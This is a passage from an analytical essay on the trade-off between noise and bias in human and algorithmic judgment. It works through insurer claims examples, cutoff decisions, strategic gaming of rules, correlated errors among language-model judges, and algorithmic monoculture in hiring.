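| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| One set of random weights for everyone | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best weights in hindsight | .25 | .40 | .30 |

A single set of random weights beat the psychologists in 77% of runs at Company A and in every run at Company B. The formulas still relied on the psychologists, who had supplied the seven ratings. The psychologists' weak point was again the last step, combining the ratings.

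At Company B, the psychologists did about as well as a method that drew new random weights for each candidate. The simulation let the total of the seven weights vary, so some candidates scored higher just because their weights were larger. This is a cruder kind of noise than changing one's mind about what matters, so the result doesn't show that the psychologists weighed the evidence almost at random. Each psychologist also assessed only about nine to fourteen candidates on average, too few for Yu and Kuncel to separate one psychologist's inconsistency from differences between psychologists.

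### How large is the gain?

In a 1981 review quoted by Armstrong, Colin Camerer concluded that bootstrapping should improve judgment under "almost any realistic task conditions". Later reviews mostly support this, but the gains they report are modest, especially for experts.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 259 task settings from 78 papers. Judges' estimates had an average correlation of .55 with the true values, compared with .64 for models of the judges. If estimates and true values both follow bell curves, a judge at .55 puts two randomly chosen cases in the right order about 69% of the time, and a model at .64 does so about 72% of the time.

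This comparison probably overstates the models' advantage. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy as G·R_e from existing data, and they note that a proper test needs new cases. Most of the settings were laboratory tasks, often with a criterion the experimenters had built from the cues, so judges had little chance to know anything beyond the cues. Where a paper gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. C averaged .17 in the settings with experts, compared with .03 for novices. The models' advantage was also smaller when judges had to find the cues themselves, had more expertise or had a chance to learn the task.

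*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) used stricter criteria. It left out studies that gave judges feedback and kept tasks that resembled real decisions. Of the 52 remaining tasks, from 35 studies, the models did better than the judges in 42, with an average gain of .07 in correlation. The gain was .12 for novices but only .03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts ran from −.07 to .10, which includes zero.

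Experts and novices mostly did different tasks, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. Students' guesses at marathon times and at graduate students' grades account for about half of the novices' average gain. The only study that gave experts and novices the same tasks was about weather forecasts, and its models did no better than the judges.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also estimated what the gain would be without measurement error and similar flaws in the data. The correction raised the overall estimate to .23 and reversed the order of the two groups, with gains of .22 for experts and .17 for novices. The overall figure is higher than those for both groups, which is odd. The corrected estimate covers only 44 of the tasks, and Kaufmann and Wittmann warn against comparing the corrected and uncorrected results directly. The uncorrected .07 is a better guide to the improvement an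 organisation would see in its own records.

The exceptions depend partly on how analysts build the models. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%, and most officers beat their own models. Goldberg then noticed that a few firms had extreme ratios, which distort a regression. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models beat their officers. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than either the officers or their models.

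### What a correlation cannot detect

Nearly all of these results are correlations, which would not change if Boyd added $5,000 to every quote. This literature therefore shows that models often rank cases better than judges do, but it provides little evidence about whether their judgments are too high or too low overall.

Goldberg's study could not have revealed such an error, because the psychologists had to spread their ratings over the 11 steps in a fixed bell-shaped pattern, which gave them all the same average. This made sense for comparing how well they told patients apart, but it removed level noise before the analysis began.

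Critics of Dawes objected that correlations don't measure how much harm particular mistakes do, such as rejecting a good student or misdiagnosing a patient. He replied that most of these decisions are choices among candidates. A university with a fixed number of places only needs to rank its applicants, and a correlation is a good measure of how well it ranks them. That is a good answer for admissions, but not for an insurer who has to set a price or a judge who has to set the length of a prison sentence.

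A formula fitted to Boyd's quotes keeps Boyd's level bias, because an ordinary regression makes the average of the formula's quotes equal the average of the quotes it was fitted to. Replacing only Boyd with the formula therefore removes noise without adding level bias, but replacing the whole department gives the company's quotes Boyd's level bias.

A few studies score forecasts by the size of their errors, a measure that includes level bias. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities around the world. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve estimates for a city and used the curve in place of the estimates. This cut the average error by 0.75°F, from 16.1°F, among people who worked unaided, and by 0.63°F, from 12.7°F, among people who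 had first seen the temperatures of an American city of their choice.

Both reductions are about 5%. The largest reduction was for cities in the southern hemisphere, which people knew least about, and American cities showed no clear benefit. Smoothing removes odd jumps from one month to the next, but a curve through estimates that are 15°F too warm all year will also be about 15°F too warm. Showing people real temperatures from another city helped far more, lowering their average error by 3.4°F compared with people who worked unaided. The forecasters were members of the public using a single cue, the month, so the figures may not apply to experts with many cues. But they do suggest that a model of the forecaster cannot remove most of the error in such forecasts.

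A bootstrapping model also keeps the judge's wrong weights. Regression leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue, so any error that rises or falls steadily with a cue stays in the formula. If Boyd always adds $3,000 for a fryer that adds $7,000 to the cost, the formula adds $3,000 too. When Boyd set the quotes himself, an unusually high one might have been right for some restaurants with fryers by luck.

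Armstrong writes that models of misguided experts end up "applying the wrong rules more consistently". In his example, 116 interviewers rated over 26,000 Israeli conscripts on their chance of success in the army. The interviewers' ratings correlated at .230 with later disciplinary records, and the models of the interviewers at .216, a tiny difference. The interviewers had favoured independent-minded conscripts, but independence does not obviously make desertion or imprisonment less likely. Part of the problem may be that the interviewers did not define success as good discipline.

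An older case, from 1917, shows that experts can all give the same factor too much weight. Experts who rated 500 ears of corn to predict the harvest agreed closely with one another, so a noise audit would have found little wrong with their ratings. A formula fitted to a typical expert reproduced the ratings well, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield because the experts overweighted ear length.

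A model's predictions can correlate better with outcomes than the judge's do, even if the model gives some cues the wrong weight. Armstrong describes 15 psychiatrists who predicted which of 40 newly admitted patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated at .49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness had almost no relation to assaults (−.03). Kaufmann and Wittmann list what appears to be the same research, with 15 psychologists added, and give its models a gain of .06 over the judges. Those models were more accurate overall, but they would still have consistently rated suspicious patients as more dangerous.

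## When does exchanging noise for bias make matters worse?

Exchanging noise for bias makes matters worse when the new bias does more harm than the noise it replaces. The usual test scores each error separately, but some losses depend on the total of the errors, on who bears them, or on which side of a cutoff a case falls. An algorithm can therefore pass the test and still do more harm than the people it replaces.

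Suppose an insurer's claims adjusters estimate what each injury claim will eventually cost. Their estimates are $2,000 too low on average, with noise of $10,000. The insurer could switch to an algorithm that estimates every claim $6,000 too low, with no noise. The calculations below use thousands of dollars, so the adjusters have a bias of 2 and noise of 10, and the algorithm has a bias of 6. (All the biases here are underestimates, so the minus signs are left out.)

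### The break-even condition

Under squared error, the algorithm is better when:

algorithm's bias² + algorithm's noise² < humans' bias² + humans' noise²

The adjusters' mean squared error is 2² + 10² = 104, and the algorithm's is 6² + 0² = 36. The algorithm's error is much lower even though its bias is three times as large, and it would remain lower until the bias reached √104, or about 10.2.

In *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write that procedures that reduce noise improve predictions "as long as they do not increase bias to a larger extent". This is correct if the changes in noise and bias are measured in squared terms, but too lenient if they are measured in dollars. An algorithm with a bias of 11 would remove 10 of noise and add only 9 of bias, but its mean squared error would be 121, compared with 104 for the adjusters.

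An insurer that has run only a noise audit doesn't know its adjusters' bias. It does know that a noise-free algorithm with a bias below 10 would be more accurate than they are, because noise alone contributes 100 to their mean squared error and any bias would add to that. But it needs real outcomes to measure the algorithm's bias.

Some noise-free rules clearly fail the test. Kahneman and his co-authors describe an early chess program that put the opponent's king in check whenever it could. It played the same way every time, and beginners beat it. They also discuss American "three strikes" laws, which impose a life sentence for a third felony whatever the circumstances. They answer that a bad rule is a reason to look for a better way of reducing noise, such as a more detailed rule or an average of several people's judgments. That is a fair answer if a better method is available, but an organisation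 often has to decide whether to use the algorithm it has.

### Total error and individual errors

An insurer has to set aside enough cash to cover the predicted cost of all its claims, so the errors in the individual predictions add up to one error in its reserves. Over 1,000 claims, the adjusters' estimates will fall short by $2 million on average. If their noise is independent from claim to claim, the standard deviation of that shortfall is only $10,000 × √1,000, or about $316,000, because the high and low errors mostly offset each other. The algorithm's estimates will fall short by $6 million every time.

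Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write that in noisy systems "errors do not cancel out. They add up." In their example, two felons who both deserve five years in prison receive three and seven, so both sentences are wrong even though their average is right. Errors add up in this way whenever each one does its own harm, as when claimants' settlements depend partly on adjusters' estimates.

The reserves are different, because only the sum matters to them. For M claims with independent noise:

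average squared error of the total = M² × bias² + M × noise²

Bias is multiplied by M² and noise only by M, so bias matters more and more as the number of claims grows. The largest bias at which the noise-free algorithm still beats the adjusters is √(4 + 100/M):

| Claims in the total | Break-even bias for the algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.02 |

With a bias of 6, the algorithm is worse once four or more claims are added together. The same arithmetic applies to a person or firm that faces the same kind of decision repeatedly. A roofing firm whose workers make dozens of claims would do better with adjusters who overestimate some claims and underestimate others than with an algorithm that underestimates every claim.

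Companies that estimate what their noise costs may overlook this. In their 2016 article, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues asked executives what it would cost to assess a case at $115,000 or at $85,000 when the right figure was $100,000. Over a year's cases, the answers added up to billions of dollars. But the executives were considering one error at a time, so their answers don't measure the cost of a thousand errors in the same direction.

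A steady bias is easy to correct once someone has measured it. When enough claims have settled, the insurer can eliminate the algorithm's error by adding 6 to every estimate. Adding 2 to every adjuster's estimate would only reduce the adjusters' squared error from 104 to 100. The exchange is therefore much safer when outcomes arrive quickly and the bias is the same for every case.

### When one group bears the error

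Suppose the insurer considers another algorithm with an average bias of 2, the same as the adjusters'. It is right for 95% of claims and 40 too low for the other 5%, perhaps because its designers left out a type of injury that needs years of care. Its squared error is 0.05 × 40² = 80, still lower than the adjusters' 104. Its total error over 1,000 claims is 2,000, which equals the adjusters' average total and varies less.

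Yet 50 claimants bear all of the algorithm's error. Their average squared error rises from 104 to 1,600, while everyone else's falls to zero. Under the adjusters, all the claimants faced the same risk of a bad estimate, and few would have received one that was $40,000 too low.

Squaring the errors penalises this concentration, but not very much. If the same average bias of 2 fell only on a share p of the claims, each of those claims would be off by 2/p and the mean squared error would be 4/p, which exceeds 104 only when p is below about 3.8%. A company that measured the average size of its errors without squaring them would see no penalty, because the average would be 2 however few people were affected.

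Noise at least spreads errors around, and some philosophers think this has moral value. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) uses John Broome's idea that a lottery can respect the claims of people who end up with nothing, because it gives each of them a chance. It argues that giving scarce goods to the same candidates every time can be unfair, and also wasteful, because nobody learns how the others would have done. (The problem grows when several organisations reject the same person.)

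This is a better argument for a planned lottery than for keeping noisy judges. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept lotteries for university courses and military drafts, but object that the lottery that decides who handles a case allocates nothing and only creates uncertainty. An adjuster's bad mood doesn't give claimants equal or known chances. An organisation could instead draw lots among candidates whose scores are too close to separate, and use the algorithm for the rest.

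### Averaging people, and the errors they share

The insurer could also reduce noise by averaging several adjusters' estimates of each claim. Suppose each estimate has noise σ, and the errors of any two panel members have correlation ρ. The average of N estimates then has N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by N², which gives:

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

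The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but ρσ² does not, because averaging cannot remove an error that every member makes. With four independent adjusters, the noise term falls from 100 to 25. Adding their squared bias of 4 gives 29, which is lower than the algorithm's 36.

Adjusters from one office, who learned from the same manager, may err in the same direction on the same claims. If ρ is .3, averaging four of their estimates gives a squared error of 51.5, and averaging twelve gives 39.8. The insurer would need more than 35 adjusters to beat the algorithm. If ρ is above .32, no number of adjusters is enough. For an algorithm, ρ is 1 because running it again repeats the same estimate.

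Kahneman was too optimistic about averaging in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, which Conversable Economist excerpted in *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). He expected twelve underwriters assessing the same risk to "eliminate the noise" and leave only bias. He also said that Google's use of at least four assessors per job candidate cuts the standard deviation of error by at least a factor of two. By the formula, four assessors halve it if their errors are independent and reduce it by less if they share errors. Even twelve assessors with independent errors leave 29% of it.

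Kohli (2026) measured this limit for language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation (ρ) of .39, so by the formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

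The majority vote of the panel of nine models was right 72% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli also estimated that panels of human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on three sets of such tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison probably favors the humans, because the majority of them defined the right answer, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

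An average correlation can also hide which cases the judges get wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which analyses panels of AI judges, distinguishes panels whose judges fail together on cases in general from panels whose judges fail together on a vulnerable subgroup. Suppose every judge is wrong on the same 5% of cases and makes independent errors on 10% of the rest. The correlation between two judges' errors is about .31, which looks moderate. Yet a large panel would get every case in that 5% wrong, while being almost perfect on the rest.

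### Yes-or-no decisions near a cutoff

Many organisations turn an estimate into a decision. Say the insurer sends a claim to a specialist if the estimate is $50,000 or more. The algorithm's estimates are 6 too low, so it never sends claims that will really cost between 50 and 56. The adjusters make mistakes over a wider range, but they don't make the same mistake every time. If their errors follow a bell curve, the chances of a wrong decision are:

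| True cost | Adjusters wrong | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12% | 0% |
| 51 | 54% | 100% |
| 55 | 38% | 100% |
| 60 | 21% | 0% |
| 70 | 4% | 0% |

Which method is better depends on how many claims fall between 50 and 56. If the insurer receives ten claims at each $1,000 step of true cost around the cutoff, the adjusters misdirect about 81 claims and the algorithm misdirects 60. If most claims cost about 55, the algorithm is much worse. Squared error doesn't reflect this difference, because it is 104 for the adjusters and 36 for the algorithm in both cases.

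In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos gives the general rule that variation adds mistakes where the usual answer to a case is right and removes some where it is wrong, because with only two options any departure from the wrong answer is correct. For a claim that will cost 51, adjusters wrongly decide against a specialist 54% of the time. If they all gave that usual answer, their error rate would rise to 100%. For a claim that will cost 60, where the usual answer is right, the same change would lower their error rate from 21% to zero.

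Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues accept that noise can produce a "lucky hit" when judgments are biased, but say that no organisation would rely on luck. They are right if errors are squared, because noise then always adds to the average error. In yes-or-no decisions, however, lucky hits lower the average error rate, so removing the noise that produces them can raise it.

In an example from the 2021 book, forecasters at an invented retailer, GoodSell, predict a market share of 44% on average, with noise of 10 percentage points, and the true share turns out to be 34%. Halving their noise raises the proportion who overshoot from 84% to 98%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the apparent deterioration an illusion because mean squared error has fallen from 200 to 125. But if GoodSell will build a warehouse when the forecast is above 35%, halving the noise does make its decision worse, because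 the chance of building a warehouse it doesn't need rises from 82% to 96%.

The harm done by each kind of mistake also matters. Domingos extends the rule to cases like cancer screening, where telling a sick patient that they are healthy is usually worse than a false alarm. Doctors who usually miss a certain tumour but sometimes catch it would do far more harm if they missed it every time, and a similar reduction in false alarms might not make up for that harm.

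Noise can also weaken the effect of a bias against a group. In Arbuzov's model of hiring, a bias adds b to the scores of one group and subtracts b from those of another, equally able group. Among candidates who score exactly at the cutoff, those from the disfavoured group are better by 2bλ on average, where λ is the share of the variation in unbiased scores that reflects true quality. If quality and noise vary equally, λ is one half and the gap is b. Removing the noise and keeping the bias doubles the gap to 2b.

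Deliberately adding noise is a poor remedy, though. Arbuzov simulated firms that hired through panels whose members had strongly correlated biases. Replacing the last panel with one executive, whose judgments were noisier, slightly reduced the spread in a group's share of hires across firms, from 17.5 to 15.0 percentage points. But it also lowered the proportion of hires who succeeded from 85.9% to 83.9%. Panels with independent biases did better on both measures, with a spread of 8.4 points and a success rate of 86.2%.

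### Rare and very large losses

Some errors do little harm until they pass a limit. Suppose a claimant is ruined if the estimate is more than 30 too low. If the adjusters' errors follow a bell curve, they ruin about 2.6 claimants in 1,000, while the algorithm that is always 6 too low ruins none. The algorithm that is 40 too low for one group ruins 50 in 1,000, about twenty times as many as the adjusters, despite its lower squared error. When the harm comes from single large errors, a small steady bias is therefore safer than noise, but a large bias against a few people is more dangerous.

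Independent errors have a larger advantage when there is a limit on the total error. If the insurer can absorb a shortfall of 3,000 on its 1,000 claims, the adjusters' shortfall will exceed that about once in 1,300 years, while the algorithm's, at 6 per claim, will exceed it every year.

The adjusters' safety depends on their errors being independent. If they all misjudge the rising price of surgery in the same year, their errors on different claims will be correlated. By the formula for averages, a correlation of just .01 raises the spread of their total error from 316 to about 1,050 and raises the chance of exceeding the limit to about one in six. An organisation can't assume it is safe just because many different people make its decisions.

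Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein say that squared error does not suit an elevator company, which wastes money if it underestimates an elevator's maximum load but may kill people if it overestimates it. They recommend making the most accurate prediction possible and then choosing a safety margin. This works well for noise, because engineers can repeat the estimate, see how much it varies and set the margin accordingly. Repeating the estimate does not reveal bias, so engineers cannot use it to work out how much margin the bias requires. If the margin is too small, every elevator of that design has the same fault.

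### People who learn the rule

A fixed rule is also easier to exploit. A dishonest claimant near the insurer's cutoff might trim a claim by $1,000 to avoid being sent to a specialist. That lowers the chance of referral by about 4 percentage points if an adjuster makes the estimate, but can lower it from 100% to zero if the algorithm does.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives the example of a university whose applicants have scores from 1 to 100 and are qualified if they score 50 or more. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming any better, but each point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance, so adding up to two points is worthwhile. If the university publishes a cutoff of 50, unqualified applicants with 48 and 49 get in. If it publishes 52, it accepts exactly the qualified applicants, but those with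 50 and 51 have to waste effort on raising their scores.

Braverman and Garg prove that, for costs of this kind, the most efficient policy accepts people with probabilities that leave nobody a reason to change their score. Efficiency means accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste. In the example, the university could accept one third of applicants who score 49, two thirds of those who score 50 and everyone who scores 51 or more. With one applicant at each score, this produces two thirds of a mistake on average and no wasted effort. The best fixed cutoff, 52, produces no mistakes, but the wasted effort equals the value of one place.

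The result covers only decisions based on a single score, and the law may require that applicants with identical records get identical answers. The university also has to keep its promise, because once applicants stop inflating their scores, it could select more accurately by returning to a strict cutoff at 50. If applicants expect that, they will start inflating their scores again. Braverman and Garg suggest that restricting decision-makers to less precise information may be easier to enforce than random choice. In some of their examples, this restriction also makes decisions equally accurate for groups that differ in how easily they can raise their scores.

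Keeping the rule secret is a weaker defence. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that hiding a fixed rule stops helping once applicants pool what they know about it. The best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed one, since a fixed rule is a randomised rule with one option. Choosing at random between two decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no tests, did better than the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. Adding more trees helped little.

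As with lotteries, these findings support deliberately designed randomness, and human noise may be a poor substitute because applicants can learn which judges are lenient. But the findings also mean that an algorithm can be more biased in use than it was on past cases. If lawyers learn which phrases change the insurer's estimates and the algorithm's bias grows from 6 to 12, its squared error rises to 144, which is higher than the adjusters'.

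### When the exchange is a bad one

Replacing noisy people with a consistent algorithm is likely to be a mistake if any of these is true:

- The algorithm's average squared bias is larger than the humans' squared bias and squared noise combined.
- The harm depends on the total over many cases, the algorithm is more biased than the people, and nobody will learn the outcomes soon enough to correct it.
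- A small group bears most of the error, and errors of that size do serious damage.
- Many cases lie close to a cutoff, on the side where the algorithm is always wrong.
- People can learn the rule and cheaply change the facts it uses.
- The organisation can afford to average several people whose errors are independent enough to beat the algorithm.

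## What happens when many organisations use the same algorithm?

When many organisations use the same algorithm and it wrongly rejects someone at one of them, the others will probably reject that person too. The number of people who miss out may not rise, because the number of jobs or university places may stay the same. But it changes who misses out, and the organisations can end up with weaker candidates overall than if each had used its own, less accurate method.

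Researchers call this situation a monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Many also use the word when organisations' algorithms are only similar, perhaps because they come from one vendor. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* notes that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use hiring tools from the same vendor, HireVue.

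### The exclusion argument

Suppose five firms each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If they share one algorithm with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 5. No firm could detect the difference from its own records, because each wrongly rejects a fifth of good applicants either way.

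Creel and Hellman (2022) draw a moral argument from this difference in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They argue that an arbitrary decision, though not usually a moral concern in itself, becomes one when the same algorithm, or several algorithms built on the same data, shuts someone out of a broad range of opportunities. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells a case from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil, in which employers kept rejecting Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

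### Measuring shared failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a measure of outcome homogenisation, the tendency of the same people to get bad outcomes from every decision-maker:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

Independent errors would produce a value of 1. For the five firms with a shared algorithm, the value is .2 / .00032 = 625.

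They then tested whether sharing training data raises this ratio. They trained three models on American census records to predict a person's employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. The models were trained either on the same people's records or on separate random samples. Sharing the records usually raised the ratio, although it barely changed the models' error rates. The ratio for racial groups stayed close to 1, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have missed most of the effect.

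Sharing a model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on one general-purpose model, CLIP, failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers from learning quirks of the small set of photographs used in the test.

A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the systems share a flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a quarter of applicants are hard to assess, and each of the five firms wrongly rejects 70% of them but only about 3% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 20%. Even if the firms' errors are otherwise independent, all five will reject about 4% of applicants, which is 130 times the rate the formula gives.

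*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison for commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The systems identified the emotion on a face, the tone of a review or a spoken command. On one set of recordings, three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. On all eleven datasets, the systems failed together more often than they would have by chance.

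Improving one system did little for the people whom every system got wrong. On average, only 10% of the improved system's gains came on cases that both its competitors got wrong, although these cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed.

People can also fail together. Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, checking the results against biopsies. The dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. But the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected by chance on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest, while the dermatologists' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin tone.

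### Shared failure in hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that are meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A separate model for each position then decides whether to recommend them, and on average it rejects 42% of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but the observed rates also exceeded a baseline that accounted for this.

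One likely cause is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. If someone plays badly one morning, that result counts in their applications to every pymetrics employer for most of a year. With a separate test for each application, the bad morning would be occasion noise affecting only one of them, but reusing the result turns it into a fixed error about that person.

In an earlier experiment, economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Bommasani and colleagues found no excess of total rejections in the results, and they suggest that such an excess may be specific to centralised algorithms. However, the economists designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree on which to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and even independent judges would keep rejecting the weakest. The pymetrics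 records include no measure of ability, so nobody can tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

Applying more widely would have helped. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants would need to apply to about 25 positions similar to those they had chosen to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, they would need to apply to only 10.

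Firms that use different language models may still reject the same applicants, because these models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 firms that each screened applicants with a randomly chosen model. About a fifth of the applicants were rejected by every firm. If each firm had accepted a random quarter of applicants, only 0.3% would have been rejected by every firm.

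Some of this agreement is desirable. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten language models to choose between pairs of invented job candidates, both before and after post-training, the later stage of training that makes a model useful as an assistant. The share of candidates whom at least nine models usually passed over rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the rise seems to have come from the models paying more attention to qualifications, as an employer would want. But post-training also made eight of the models less favourable to older candidates. Afterwards, the models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 45, compared with 14.5% of those under 35.

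### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan object that the exclusion argument leaves out competition between firms. When a firm hires its top candidate, that person leaves the market, and the runner-up may be the next firm's first choice. So a candidate rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by all of them, even if the firms share a ranking.

In their example, Firm 1 and then Firm 2 each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and C misses out in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations, and C can miss out in two ways:

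- Firm 1 ranks A first (2 of its 6 orders) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (3 of its 6 orders), which gives 6 combinations.
- Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C, which gives another 6.

C therefore misses out in 12 of 36 combinations, the same one-third share as 2 of 6. When the firms rank separately, C can be every firm's second choice and still miss out, because the firms have different favourites.

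The five-firm calculation gave a different answer because it assumed that a firm accepts everyone its method approves. Under that assumption, five independent firms would accept more people in total than five firms sharing an algorithm, which is impossible if the number of jobs is fixed.

This reply is strong for hiring and university admissions, but it doesn't work for medical diagnosis or speech recognition, because a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing away from another. In those fields, shared errors increase the number of people who never get a correct result. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future research.

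Hedden and Raghavan also discuss an unpublished argument by Creel that applicants have a chance at a job only if a human considers their application. If so, a shared screening algorithm takes chances away even if the number of jobs stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an applicant rejected by the algorithm can still have had a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of the title when the season began. They concede that an interview can be useful practice or encouragement for someone who doesn't get the job.

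Even with a fixed number of jobs, whether a monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole group depends on the available algorithms. If every algorithm ranks some group last, but the group varies between algorithms, then sharing one algorithm leaves a group with no jobs, while using many may leave some jobs for every group. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture of algorithms occasionally could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan consider neither assumption obviously more realistic. The results on age suggest a third possibility, in which most algorithms are biased against the same group and using several gives that group little protection.

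### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

A monoculture can also harm the firms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

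Suppose there are three candidates, worth $300,000, $200,000 and $100,000 to whichever firm hires them. A recruiter's first choice is the best candidate 57% of the time, and the algorithm's is 60% of the time. (In this example, each swap of neighbours that separates a ranking from the true order makes the ranking half as likely for a recruiter and .46 times as likely for the algorithm.) The average value of a firm's hire, in thousands of dollars, is then:

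| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 224.1 | 222.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 227.7 | 223.6 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it and get 223.6 each. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have got 224.1.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. Second, the firm hiring second gets a better candidate if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

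The proof begins with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as a recruiter. If both firms use it, the firm that hires second takes the algorithm's second choice. It would do better with its own recruiter, whose first choice may still be available. But if the algorithm were nearly perfect, even its second choice would be better than the recruiter's pick. So at some accuracy in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method. If both firms use the algorithm at that accuracy, each does as well as it would with a recruiter against a rival using the algorithm. That is worse than if both used recruiters, because a more accurate rival leaves worse candidates behind. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it, but their hires are still worse than if both used recruiters.

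The loss in the example is only about $600 per hire. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that in a more general version of the model, when firms choose freely, the total value of their hires is always at least half of the best possible. Losing half would still be severe, but Hedden and Raghavan say the loss can be much smaller outside pathological cases.

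### Many independent evaluators

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) found a much larger advantage for independent evaluation when there are many firms. In its model, an applicant's score is their true value plus a random error. Each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, which is set so that the firm fills its jobs exactly, and applicants take the offer they like best.

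If all the firms share an algorithm, each applicant has one score, and an unlucky error makes every firm reject them. If the firms evaluate independently, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, so their highest score decides whether they get a job. Peng and Garg prove that under independent evaluation, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants as the number of firms grows, however noisy each firm's evaluations are.

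Luck inflates an applicant's highest score, but that score is still informative because, with many evaluations, nearly everyone's is inflated by a similar amount. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to the gap in ability between two applicants. A single evaluation of each puts the better applicant ahead 76% of the time, while comparing the best of 25 scores for each does so about 92% of the time. The error equation leaves out this benefit of noise between firms because it measures the error of each evaluation separately.

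The result depends on the type of noise. In a later paper, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg prove the opposite for errors with heavy tails, where huge errors are fairly common. The highest score then usually goes to the applicant with the largest error in their favour. With enough firms, every applicant has the same chance of a job, whatever their ability.

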